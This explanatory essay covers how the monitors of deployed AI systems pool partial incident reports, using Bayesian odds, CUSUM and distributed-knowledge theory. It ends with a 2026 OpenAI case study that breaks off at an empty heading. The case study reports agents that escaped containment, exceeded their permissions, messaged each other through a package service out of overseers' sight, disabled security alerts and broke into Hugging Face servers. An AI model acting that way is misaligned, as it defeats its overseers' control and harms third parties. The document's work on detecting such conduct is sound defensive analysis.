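# How the monitors of a deployed AI system pool partial observations of incidents

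## Who watches a deployed AI system and what each one records

A company that deploys an AI system watches it in many ways at once. Programs screen the text going in and out, other AI models read the system's reasoning, and alarms track servers and spending. Engineers, reviewers, customers and other outsiders also notice things. A monitor is any person or program that observes the system and can report what it observes. An incident is an event, or a linked series of events, in which the system caused harm or acted outside its limits. A monitor rarely observes a whole incident. It makes a partial observation, which is too little by itself to show what is happening. Pooling means combining the reports of several monitors before anyone judges what is going on. The usual obstacle is the local log, a record that only one monitor or team keeps and reads.

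Suppose a company's AI agent sends invoices for small businesses. On a Monday, a customer complains that her client received the same invoice eleven times. The infrastructure team sees that computing costs rose by a third over the weekend. A program that scans stored transcripts (the written record of what the agent read, reasoned and did) flags one in which the agent keeps repeating a finished task. All three observations have the same cause, which is that the invoicing tool returns an error message after it has succeeded, so the agent tries again. But the support team apologises and closes the ticket, the infrastructure team attributes the cost to month-end, and the reviewer who opens the transcript judges the agent's behaviour clumsy but harmless.

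None of them is careless, but each reads a different log. The support ticket contains an account number, the cost alarm contains the name of the invoicing tool, and the transcript contains both. A detail like this, which shows that two reports belong together, is called a shared identifier. Anyone who read the transcript beside the other two records could have used these identifiers to match them in a minute.

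### The monitors

Deployment begins before a product goes on sale. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, when staff train and test it in sealed-off environments, internal deployment, when employees use it for practical work, and external deployment, when other people and organisations can use it. By November 2026 OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, and in every internal deployment where a model can use tools (software through which it acts). According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, employees can give a model access to the wider internet, workplace chat, code repositories and internal infrastructure. The monitors of internal deployments look for data leaks and attempts to get round security limits.

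Most of the published detail is about monitoring in research and internal use. For products that customers use, OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* lists monitoring methods only in general terms: classifiers, rules, content review systems, and manual and automated analysis. Still, the kinds of monitor and what they miss are much the same wherever a system runs.

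| Monitor | What it can observe | What it misses | Where its record usually goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live classifier: a small program that scores text as it passes | Nearly every exchange, within moments | Whatever happened before or outside that exchange | The safety team's database, and often nowhere if the score is low |
| Chain-of-thought monitor: a model that reads another model's written reasoning as well as its actions | Stated intentions, use of tools | Reasoning that the model never writes out | A queue belonging to the safety or alignment team |
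| Later review of stored transcripts | Whole sessions, at leisure | The moment when someone could have stepped in | The reviewing team's own queue |
| Infrastructure and security alarms | Cost, load, errors, network connections | Why the agent acted, and what it told the user | Operations dashboards, security logs |
| On-call staff | The live system during a fault | Anything that set off no alarm on their rota | Tickets, chat threads, memory |
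| Human reviewers | Context that a program misjudges | All but a small sample | Verdicts in a review tool |
| Users | The result: a wrong answer, a missing file | The inside of the system, and other users' troubles | Support tickets, public posts |
| Outside parties, such as business customers or victims | Damage or odd traffic at their own end | Which system or session caused it | Their own logs, police or press reports |

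Automated monitors tend to work in stages, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement. Filters and fast classifiers screen inputs and outputs as they pass, slower and heavier classifiers re-examine what the fast ones flag, and offline monitors periodically search aggregated logs for failures that the live classifiers may not be able to detect.

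OpenAI built a more elaborate version, described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), with four automated layers ahead of any human response. The first consists of activation probes, lightweight classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity instead of its words. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI sets the probes to err towards false alarms and still sends a random 5% of what they let through to the next layer, in case they missed something. In that second layer, a reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. Frontier training runs and the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to this reviewer. An investigative agent then takes whatever the reviewer flags, reads further back and reconstructs the order of events. For sensitive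 workloads, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, the system also compares the transcript with network logs and other telemetry before deciding whether to alert a person. This last step pools observations on a small scale by checking the agent's written account against machine records.

A network log also makes up for a weakness of chain-of-thought monitors, which depend on what the watched model writes. OpenAI points out that a model whose reasoning states that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves the intention out. The log does not depend on what the model writes in its reasoning, but it contains no information about motive.

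People still do much of the monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Cloud incidents include ordinary outages, so the share may well differ for an agent that misbehaves while every server runs normally. It is still plausible that people report many of those incidents too. When a harm affects many people slightly, the provider may have no way to detect it, and discovery then depends on someone affected filing a bug report or going to the police or a newspaper.

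### The path of an anomaly report

An anomaly report records something unexpected before anyone knows whether it matters. It may turn out to concern an incident, a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not) or nothing. The report passes through detection, recording, triage, escalation, a decision and closure, and people can lose it at four points.

The looping invoice transcript reaches human reviewers through the process described in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from GovAI, a research institute for AI governance. The paper covers agents that AI companies use for their own work, but the steps apply equally well to a commercial agent. A separate model reads transcripts of the agent's actions and flags suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and decide how to respond. The monitoring is offline,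 meaning it happens after the agent has acted, so the eleven invoices have gone out before any reviewer sees the transcript.

People who notice an incident do not always record it. An engineer may notice the loop and restart the tool without filing a report. Monitoring programs leave gaps too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that some traffic may be exempt from monitoring entirely and that monitoring records may be incomplete. It also says that, as of September 2026, developers did not disclose how much internal agent activity they monitor. OpenAI partly filled that gap in October by listing the training runs, evaluations and internal traffic that it covers, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Sometimes the monitored system itself stops the reports. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI describes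 a user who told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat program. The agent took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. Near misses are especially likely to go unrecorded. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect them systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

If the monitor does record its flag, the flag goes into a queue that belongs to the team running the monitor. The second danger is that nobody outside that team looks there. The support agent with the duplicate invoices has no login for that queue and may not know it exists.

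Teams next triage the reports, deciding which deserve attention and how soon. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) sets out a response framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in which teams rank incidents by potential impact and urgency. The advice is sound, but a single partial observation is poor evidence of either impact or urgency.

Much of the triage is now automatic, and outsiders know little about what it discards. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, tests its monitors on constructed transcripts that contain harmful actions. GovAI observes that Anthropic publishes how often the monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) combines Anthropic's own figures on its internal agents, which show that monitors flag roughly 100,000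 transcripts a week and people review about 50, or one in 2,000. Software therefore settles nearly every flagged transcript. This doesn't prove that the filtering fails, because filters exist to remove false alarms and the 50 are selected, not drawn at random. The ratio also doesn't show whether the software compared a transcript with any others before dismissing it.

The invoice transcript is one of the few that a reviewer reads. She sees an agent repeating itself, finds no attempt to deceive anyone or access anything forbidden, and closes the report. Her decision was right given what she could see, which is why this third loss, a report judged alone and closed, is so hard to eliminate through training. Some harms look insignificant individually and become severe only in aggregate. Closing the report can also do more damage than leaving it unread, since a colleague who searches the queue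 a month later will find the transcript marked "no issue" and move on.

If she had been less sure, she would have escalated the report, passing it to people with the authority to act. OpenAI, for example, sends likely violations of critical security boundaries to its safety, security and research teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's monitors flagged a breach during a training run within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to the company's account in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

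The fourth loss is context, without which even a prompt report is no help. "Agent repeated a finished task, low severity" accurately summarises the invoice transcript, but it is useless to the team that maintains the tool because the reviewer left out the account number and the error message. Sidhu and colleagues say an investigator needs technical information about how users interacted with the system, what actions the agent took, and what changed in its task or permissions. They also list organisational information, such as design changes after release, the documented safeguards and how they were approved.

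The people who receive the report then decide whether to repair the tool, pause the agent, warn customers, or do nothing. Closing the incident records the outcome. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes post-release monitoring and, where applicable, investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments, so a mistaken closure can distort a later judgement about the whole model. The field has not settled whether repeats of one failure count as one incident or many. If a support team closes each duplicate-invoice complaint separately, its log will show many trivial incidents instead of a serious one.

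### Why the logs stay apart

A company's records end up unconnected without anyone intending it, because each tool organizes its records by what its users need. Support software files them by customer, a cost alarm by service and hour, and a transcript store by session. The labels differ too, since AI has no standard scheme for classifying incidents, and one team's "severe" may not match another's.

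Team boundaries divide observations further, often for good reasons. OpenAI runs separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for cases that call for intervention, such as unauthorised access, while the alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying. The two jobs differ in urgency and require different skills. But one transcript can matter to both, and one investigator may need a fact that the other regards as a mere curiosity. Observations are even more divided between companies. The signs of a single incident may lie with partner companies, cloud providers, downstream developers and the makers of applications that build on the model's output, and Sidhu and colleagues observe that no single actor can see all of them.

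Privacy is the most legitimate reason to limit who may read transcripts, since they contain what customers typed. Even the business that deployed a model may be unable to see some of what users give it. Replacing names with codes helps only partly, because research on re-identification shows that attackers can still recover sensitive information. Pooling records makes privacy harder to protect, because the account number that lets an engineer match a complaint to a transcript also identifies a particular person.

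Anthropic flags one or two in every thousand transcripts, according to Pistillo and colleagues, which implies between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week from internal agents alone. Monitoring at that scale costs money. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute (the computing spent on running models) that it monitors, Help Net Security reports. Developers therefore often use cheap monitors for most traffic and reserve stronger ones for riskier work, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that this sorting can mistakenly send high-risk activity to a weak monitor. Human attention is even more limited. Someone has to check every alert, so each team looks at its own queue and sets its threshold according to how many alerts it can handle. This excludes weak reports that might have meant something only when read alongside another team's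 log.

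## How weak reports add up: the arithmetic of pooling

A report that is too weak to act on still changes the probability that something is wrong. The size of the change depends on the report's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the report is if there is a problem than if there isn't. If a monitor flags 80% of the sessions in which an agent misbehaves and 10% of those in which the agent behaves well, a flag's likelihood ratio is 80/10, or 8. A company can estimate the first percentage by running the monitor on constructed examples of misbehaviour, and the second by checking a random sample of ordinary sessions.

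### Multiplying the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. If 1 session in 1,000 contains a real problem, the prior odds (the odds before any report arrives) are 1 to 999. Each independent report multiplies them by its likelihood ratio, L:

posterior odds = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

One report with a ratio of 8 gives odds of 8 to 999, a probability of about 0.8%. A second raises the probability to 6%, a third to 34% and a fourth to about 80%. Four teams that each hold one of these reports would each be right to think a problem very unlikely, but if all four close their reports, they dismiss a case that is probably real.

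Monitors are "independent" here if, once we know whether there is a problem, one monitor's report doesn't help predict whether another will report. Independent monitors will still often agree because they respond to the same problem, but in practice their mistakes must have separate causes. If one dashboard raises an alarm and three engineers file reports after looking at it, the company has four records but only one piece of evidence, and the probability is still 0.8%.

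How probable a problem must be before someone acts depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In *Sensor Networking for Detection*, Blum adds the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, which is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, and compares the sum with the logarithm of the prior odds against a problem. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, that threshold is 6.9. Each report adds 2.1, so four reports are needed to cross it. This threshold treats a missed problem and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold falls to 2.3 and two reports are enough. The same reasoning applies to real warnings, such as those at OpenAI between May and July 2026 that nobody put together, although the ratios for real warnings are rarely known.

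### Counting reports

A company that can't estimate a ratio for every report can still count the reports. Suppose 20 monitors work independently, and each files a report in 5% of quiet weeks and 25% of weeks with a real problem. The company has to choose how many reports in one week should trigger an investigation.

| Reports needed to act | False alarm in a quiet week | Problem weeks caught |
|---|---|---|
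| 1 | 64% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 26% | 98% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 91% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 77% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 59% |

Investigating after a single report misses almost no real problems, but it produces about 33 false alarms over a year of quiet weeks. If 1 week in 50 has a real problem, only about 3% of the investigations will find one, and the staff may well stop taking them seriously. Waiting for four reports reduces the false alarms to about one a year, and half of the investigations then find a real problem. But nearly a quarter of problem weeks pass without an investigation. A company that worries more about missing a problem than about wasted work might investigate after three reports, or do a quick check after two and wake someone up after four.

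*Decentralized Detection*, Tsitsiklis's survey of the mathematics of combining sensors, shows that when the monitors are alike and each sends only yes or no, the number of each answer holds all the information in their messages. Silence counts as a no. Exactly one of the 20 monitors reports in 38% of weeks without a problem but in only 2% of weeks with one, so a single report is evidence that nothing is wrong if the other 19 monitors are silent. A team that reads only its own log doesn't know whether the other monitors reported, so it must act on its one report or ignore it without that evidence.

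### Adding evidence over time

A weekly count starts again from zero each Monday, so a slow problem can produce three reports a week indefinitely without setting off the four-report rule. *SPC slides 7*, a university lecture on quality control, makes the general point that a check on current data alone discards useful recent history, and that accumulating evidence can detect a small, persistent shift much faster. The usual method is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running score, W:

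W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + sum over monitors of the log likelihood ratios at t)

Evidence of a problem raises the score and evidence of normal running lowers it, but never below zero. Without that floor, the score would fall far below zero over a quiet year, and evidence of a new problem would have to make up the whole deficit before anyone noticed.

The figures below are invented and describe an invoicing agent whose tool breaks on day 5. Each monitor's figure is the natural logarithm of that day's likelihood ratio, and the alarm goes off when W reaches 4.

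| Day | Support tickets | Computing cost | Transcript flags | Sum | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 5 | +0.6 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | +0.3 | +0.7 | +0.5 | +1.5 | 2.4 |
| 7 | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 | 3.1 |
| 8 | +0.7 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +1.6 | 4.7 |

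No reading in the table exceeds 0.7, a likelihood ratio of about 2. If each team had run its own CUSUM, the scores on day 8 would have been 1.4, 2.1 and 1.6, all far below the threshold of 4. The pooled score reaches 4.7. *Sequential analysis in a continuous spin-noise quantum sensor* (2025), a physics paper that uses the same test, describes CUSUM as in effect checking at every step whether the record is more likely, by a given factor, under some earlier change than under no change. A threshold of 4 sets that factor at about 55.

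A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. Every method faces this trade-off, but *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) credits Moustakides with proving that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms. The proof assumes that the analyst knows in advance what the data look like before and after the change. That may be nearly true for a familiar fault, but the analyst can only guess what the data will look like after a new kind of misbehaviour begins.

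Pooling shortens the wait because independent monitors' evidence adds up. *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection with Composite Post-Change Distribution* (2014) gives the minimum average delay as |log α| / D when false alarms are very rare, where α is the false alarm rate and D is the average log likelihood ratio from each round of observations once the problem has begun. If the 20 monitors from the counting example are allowed one false alarm in 1,000 weeks, |log α| is 6.9. At that rate, one monitor, which supplies about 0.225 a week, would need roughly 31 weeks. All 20 together supply 4.5 a week and would need about a week and a half. The formula is only approximate at such short delays, but the difference is too large for that to matter.

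The teams can get much of this benefit without handing over their raw data. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes a variant called SUM-CuSum, in which each monitor keeps its own running score and a central program adds the scores. A support team could therefore share a number without sharing what customers wrote. A small drawback is that the company would need a higher threshold to avoid extra false alarms. In the invented series, the three separate scores add up to between 0.3 and 0.8 on each of the first four days, when the fully pooled score is at or near zero.

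### What "alarm" and "no alarm" leave out

Most monitors send only an alarm or nothing, which conveys much less than a likelihood ratio. The theory of decentralised detection is about how much this worsens detection. In its basic model, several sensors each make an observation and choose one of a few possible messages, and a fusion centre makes the final decision from the messages. Tenney and Sandell began this work in 1981 with two sensors that each had two possible messages. They proved that, if the observations are independent, each sensor can decide optimally by comparing its likelihood ratio with a threshold. Tsitsiklis extended the result to more sensors and more messages.

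So a threshold is the right way to produce an alarm, but the alarm still loses information. Take a monitor with four possible readings:

| Reading | Frequency when all is well | Frequency with a problem | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 70% | 30% | 0.43 |
| Odd | 20% | 25% | 1.25 |
| Worrying | 9% | 25% | 2.8 |
| Extreme | 1% | 20% | 20 |

Suppose the monitor sends the same alarm for its two highest readings, "worrying" and "extreme". An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, because it occurs in 45% of problem cases and 10% of others. If two such monitors send alarms and the prior is 1 in 1,000, the recipient calculates a probability of 2%. The recipient can't tell whether the alarms came from two "worrying" readings, which justify only 0.8%, or two "extreme" readings, which justify 29%.

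The information lost below the alarm threshold is easier to overlook. A "no alarm" report has a likelihood ratio of 0.61, so it counts as mild evidence that nothing is wrong. If three monitors all have an "odd" reading, their evidence should nearly double the odds of a problem. But "odd" readings fall below the threshold, so all three monitors report "no alarm", and pooling those reports cuts the odds by more than three quarters.

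One way to measure the overall loss is by the drop in Chernoff information, the rate at which the chance of a wrong decision shrinks as observations accumulate. *Large Deviations Performance of Consensus+Innovations Distributed Detection with Non-Gaussian Observations* (2011) proves that pooling the full evidence of N similar, independent sensors multiplies this rate by N. In the example above, the alarm preserves about two thirds of the information, so a company would need three alarm-only monitors to match two that send their full readings.

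One-bit alarms can still be a good choice. *Rate Allocation for Decentralized Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2015) describes a result by Chamberland and Veeravalli for sensors that share a fixed message capacity. If one bit preserves at least half of the information in an observation, the best design uses as many one-bit sensors as the channel allows. But the result concerns radio sensors, for which every bit takes up scarce capacity. A company's internal log has room for a severity score, and Tsitsiklis cites numerical work in which four or five possible messages sometimes performed almost as well as full pooling. A short severity scale may therefore recover most of the information that an alarm loses.

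Tsitsiklis also warns against reading a sensor's message as its local decision, because the messages that produce the best final decision can be very poor local decisions. A reviewer who thinks a looping transcript is probably harmless can be right and still do the most useful thing by reporting it, because someone else may have the complaint that goes with it. A review tool that has reviewers judge only whether a transcript shows a problem, and not whether it would help someone who has other evidence, will lose reports.

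Some sensor networks save energy by letting a sensor transmit only when its evidence is extreme in either direction, which Blum notes reduces accuracy somewhat. A recipient can learn from a monitor's silence only if the monitor is working. When the agent at OpenAI disabled its security alerts, for example, the absence of alerts was not evidence of safety.

The route a report takes also matters. In a chain of command, each person combines a personal observation with a yes or no from the person before and passes on another yes or no. With two people, this works at least as well as having both report to a third who has no observation of their own. But Tsitsiklis shows that if there is a limit to how strong any one observation can be, the last person's chance of error never falls below some fixed level, however long the chain. When everyone reports directly to one place, the chance of error falls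 exponentially as their number grows. An escalation path that reduces each report to "serious" or "not serious" at every step has the same weakness as a long chain. Letting monitors see summaries of one another's observations can help in some arrangements, according to *The Value of Feedback in Decentralized Detection* (2011).

### Facts that no single monitor knows

Sometimes reports fit together so exactly that nobody needs to calculate odds. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines distributed knowledge for such cases. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything its members know would know that fact. If one member knows A, and another knows that A implies B, the group has distributed knowledge of B even if neither member knows B.

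The invoice fault fits this definition. The support team knows about the duplicates, the transcript reviewer knows that the AI agent repeated the task after each error message, and an engineer knows that the tool returns this message even when it succeeds. Together these facts imply the cause, which nobody in the company knows yet.

Halpern and Moses arrange such states in a hierarchy. It rises from distributed knowledge to facts that someone in the group knows, then to facts that everyone knows, and finally to common knowledge, which everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. They call moving a fact from distributed knowledge to something that at least one member knows "fact discovery". Their example is deadlock, in which several programs wait for one another in a circle and none can continue. Because deadlock is a property of the whole system, the evidence for it lies in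 separate places until a detection program brings it together.

Halpern and Moses also point out that the levels can merge into one if all the processors share a memory and base their knowledge on its contents. This is the theory's best argument for a single shared incident log, but it describes an ideal. With a real log, someone still has to read the right entries together and draw the conclusion. They also count only true things as knowledge, whereas an anomaly report can be wrong, so a company still needs likelihood ratios for doubtful reports.

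### When pooling misleads

Duplicated evidence is the most dangerous error because it makes a weak case look overwhelming. Exact copies are easy to discount once someone spots them, but partial dependence is harder to see and does nearly as much damage. The four monitors in the earlier example each flag 80% of real problems and 10% of harmless sessions. Suppose a faulty software update sets off all four at once in 1% of harmless sessions, without changing each monitor's overall false-alarm rate. All four now flag about 1 harmless session in 100, compared with 1 in 10,000 if they were independent. The combined likelihood ratio drops from 4,096 to about 41, and the probability of a real problem from 80% to 4%. Two AI monitors built on the same model, or two that read the same transcript, could easily share a weakness of this size. A network log is more valuable as a second source because it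 is likely to fail for different reasons.

Tsitsiklis notes that independence also breaks down when the sensors are looking for an unknown signal. This applies to many AI incidents, because nobody knows beforehand what form the misbehaviour will take. When observations depend on one another, even choosing the best messages for two sensors is an NP-complete problem, so no known method stays fast as the number of possible observations grows. Dependent sensors can still add information. In one of his examples, two sensors see exactly the same thing, but each reports a different detail, and the fusion centre reconstructs the whole observation from the two messages. Similarly, it can be useful to ask two people who watched the same failure, as long as their reports aren't counted as independent.

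When a problem is very rare, even several honest, independent reports can leave it unlikely. If only 1 session in a million contains the problem, four reports with a likelihood ratio of 8 each raise its probability to just 0.4%, and it takes seven to make the problem more likely than not. Anthropic's internal agents produce at least an estimated 50 million transcripts a week. If four independent monitors each wrongly flagged 10% of those, all four would agree on about 5,000 harmless transcripts, a hundred times as many as people there review. Agreement among monitors is therefore much weaker evidence when a program has searched millions of cases for it than when someone already had reason to examine the case.

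Pooling can also hide one good report among many uninformative ones. Suppose that a bank reports a forged payment by an AI agent, with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, and that none of the company's 19 other monitors can see payments. Under the four-report rule, the bank's report is not enough because it is only one report. Multiplying the odds works better, but only if the analyst treats the silent monitors correctly. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the bank's report alone makes a problem about 50% likely. If the analyst gives each silent monitor a ratio of 0.79, as in the counting example, the 19 silences reduce the probability to about 1%. A monitor that could not have seen the problem should have a ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

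CUSUM has the same difficulty. *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection* (2012) warns that including unaffected sensors adds noise and can cause long detection delays. In simulations with ten sensors, *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) compares the sum of the sensors' scores with the largest score. The largest score detects the change sooner when one or two sensors are affected, and the sum detects it sooner when three or more are. People usually don't know how many monitors a new problem will reach, so researchers have tried compromises. One, which *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection* (2014) attributes to Mei, adds only the few highest scores. *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection* proposes a mixture rule that assumes a certain fraction of sensors is affected and gives little weight to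 weak scores. A company can get a similar result by running two rules together, one that escalates any very strong report at once and another that adds up the weak ones.

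## OpenAI, May to July 2026: warnings that were not put together

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents running in OpenAI's internal training and tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had meant to cut the agents off from the internet and, in most cases, from each other. But since May they had been leaving each other messages in an internal service that supplies software packages, and they had repeatedly reached the internet. During the break-in, they ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release.

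OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of this in May, June and early July. Nearly everything known about those warnings comes from two accounts OpenAI published on 26 August, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They time many of the agents' actions to the minute but include very little of what employees told each other, so the dates of the warnings are much clearer than the reasons for each decision.

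### The warnings in order

The package service was a copy of Artifactory, made by the software company JFrog, that OpenAI hosted itself. The message board inside it began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking for a file it needed for its task. Other agents found the note and added their own. Most of the later warnings concern ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off so the results would show everything the models could do.

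| When | Who noticed | What they could see | What they decided | Who lacked the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using the message board, and internet access that OpenAI did not allow | Nothing that OpenAI reports | The leaders of the July response |
| 27 June | A security tool, then on-call responders | Port scanning, which the responders traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the board | The run need not stop | The leaders of the July response |
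| 5 July | A monitoring alert after an outage, then incident responders | A failed package service containing an unauthorised administrator account | Rebuild the service and close the known weakness; tests resumed on 7 July | The leaders themselves, who did not know about the board |
| 19 July | A security tool, then responders | Unusual account activity linked to the package service | Stop the ExploitGym runs and investigate | Everyone at OpenAI, at first, as to any link with Hugging Face |

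OpenAI dates the first sighting to about 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in. In its two accounts, OpenAI does not identify the team, explain how the team interpreted the board, or mention anyone the team told.

The June responders learned the most. They traced an alert about port scanning, in which a program checks machines for open network connections, to a particular test and to the board where its agents were writing. They also saw that the agents were using the package service to move through the network, but apparently not that agents had gained administrator rights over that service the day before. Responders found evidence of this only on 5 July, after another week of heavy agent activity.

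That activity brought the service down late on 4 July. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had a rebuilt copy online by 01:16 on 6 July. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect. Security tests resumed on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, had a new board that afternoon, and were inside Hugging Face's systems three days later.

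The alert that led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. It concerned the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own network, which the company describes as separate from the events at Hugging Face. Between the alert and 17:37, when responders began stopping the tests, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI linked its agents to the events at Hugging Face on 20 July, after the two companies compared their findings.

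### Reports that nobody joined

By 5 July, OpenAI's employees had enough information between them to see that agents in separate runs were sharing what they learned. One team had watched an agent use the board, on-call staff had traced the board to a security test, and incident responders had found an unauthorised administrator account in the same service. As far as the record shows, nobody had all three facts, so this was distributed knowledge in Halpern and Moses's sense.

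Each report described agents doing something that OpenAI had tried to prevent, so each was good evidence of a problem by itself, unlike the weak reports in the arithmetic of pooling. Pooling them would have changed what people thought the problem was. On 5 July it looked like a software flaw that had let agents obtain rights they shouldn't have had, and engineers closed the route. Read with the two earlier reports, the same evidence would have looked like a practice that agents had kept up for six weeks, in training as well as in tests. Closing one route doesn't end such a practice, because an agent that finds another route can tell the others.

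The events of 8 July support this reading. According to the technical report, the agents that built the second board used a model whose training had overlapped with the first board and the unintended internet access. The rebuild removed the old messages and the known weakness, but testing resumed with a model that had already had the chance to learn from both. OpenAI concedes that it did not understand at the time what the board and the internet access implied for containing its models.

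OpenAI reported one of its 5 July findings, the software flaw, to JFrog the next day, as security teams routinely do with flaws in other companies' products. It had no equally obvious place to report the messages between agents. OpenAI observes that new kinds of agent behaviour don't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising them may take several specialist teams. A security engineer might have seen the board as odd model behaviour, while an alignment researcher might have seen it as a network security flaw, so either could have assumed that it was the other's job.

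A shared incident log addresses this failure more directly than the others in the case. Every report from May to July should have named the package service, so the name was an obvious shared identifier. Searching for the name alone would have worked poorly, because many research workloads fetched software from the service and reports of ordinary faults must have mentioned it too. Adding "agents" and "messages" would have made the search far narrower. But it would have found the May team's observation only if the team had written it down, which OpenAI doesn't report, and had used words that someone else would think to search for.

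OpenAI writes that the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders of the response. That could mean that nobody told them and they had no access to the June findings. It could also mean that the findings were in a ticket they could have opened but didn't while they were trying to restore a service that many people needed. A shared log solves the first problem, but it solves the second only if someone has the job of searching it. The natural time to search was before the tests resumed, when the service was already running again and a search would only have delayed the tests.

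*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), an article from the cybersecurity advisory firm IANS, similarly advises companies to centralise their logs and compare agents' behaviour across runs, because some actions look suspicious only when seen together. This is good advice, but at OpenAI the individual sightings were already suspicious enough on their own. Comparing them would mainly have shown how long the behaviour had lasted and how far it had spread.

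### The decision of 27 June

In June, the on-call staff knew about the board and about the movement through the network, but still advised that the run could continue. This was a failure of triage, and combining the reports would have achieved little if everyone who read them had reached the same verdict.

OpenAI gives no reason for the advice, but the test itself suggests one. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so a network scan during a run may have seemed close to normal. If so, its likelihood ratio was close to 1. The board was stronger evidence, because nothing in the task required agents in separate runs to write to each other. If the responders judged the alert they had received and not the board they then discovered, they treated the board as weaker evidence than it was.

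They may also have mistaken the messages for a permitted feature. OpenAI lets agents delegate work and communicate through a purpose-built tool in a fraction of its training and test runs. Someone who knew this, but didn't know the settings of this test, could have seen agents exchanging notes and assumed it was allowed. A line in the test's description saying that its agents must not communicate would have removed the doubt.

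OpenAI records the on-call staff's view on whether the run had to stop, but not whether anyone asked who else should know. The choice of question may have mattered as much as the answer. A person can reasonably decline to halt an expensive test and still send two sentences to the team that trains the model. Tsitsiklis's work on sensors showed that the most useful message to pass on often differs from the best local decision. If a report can lead only to stopping the run or closing the ticket, a report of anything short of an emergency is closed without reaching anyone else.

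A shared log might have changed the responders' verdict. They would have seen that another team had found the same board a month earlier, along with forbidden internet access, which should have made it harder to treat the board as a peculiarity of one test. But a leader who found the June entry on 5 July would also have read that the people who investigated the board saw no need to stop the run, and might have accepted that verdict. Recording the observation separately from the verdict would have lowered that risk, because the leader could then have reconsidered the observation in light of the outage.

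Outside critics have been hardest on the failure to follow up. Jake Williams, one of the specialists IANS consulted, argues that the security team knew agents were exploiting the package service and still didn't add monitoring to catch further attempts, which he calls "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI's list of repairs from 5 and 6 July partly supports him, because it includes no new monitor. The company removed a shared credential, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service and restricted the requests that agents could make. These repairs had some effect, since three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. By 8 July the agents had found another way out, and OpenAI doesn't report that any alarm went off.

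Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* is milder in its criticism, saying that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. These are different failures. The leaders of the July response missed the board, while the on-call staff in June saw it but did not act on it. Training people to share information would help the leaders, but the on-call staff needed a clearer rule about which behaviour justifies stopping a test.

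### Tests without a monitor

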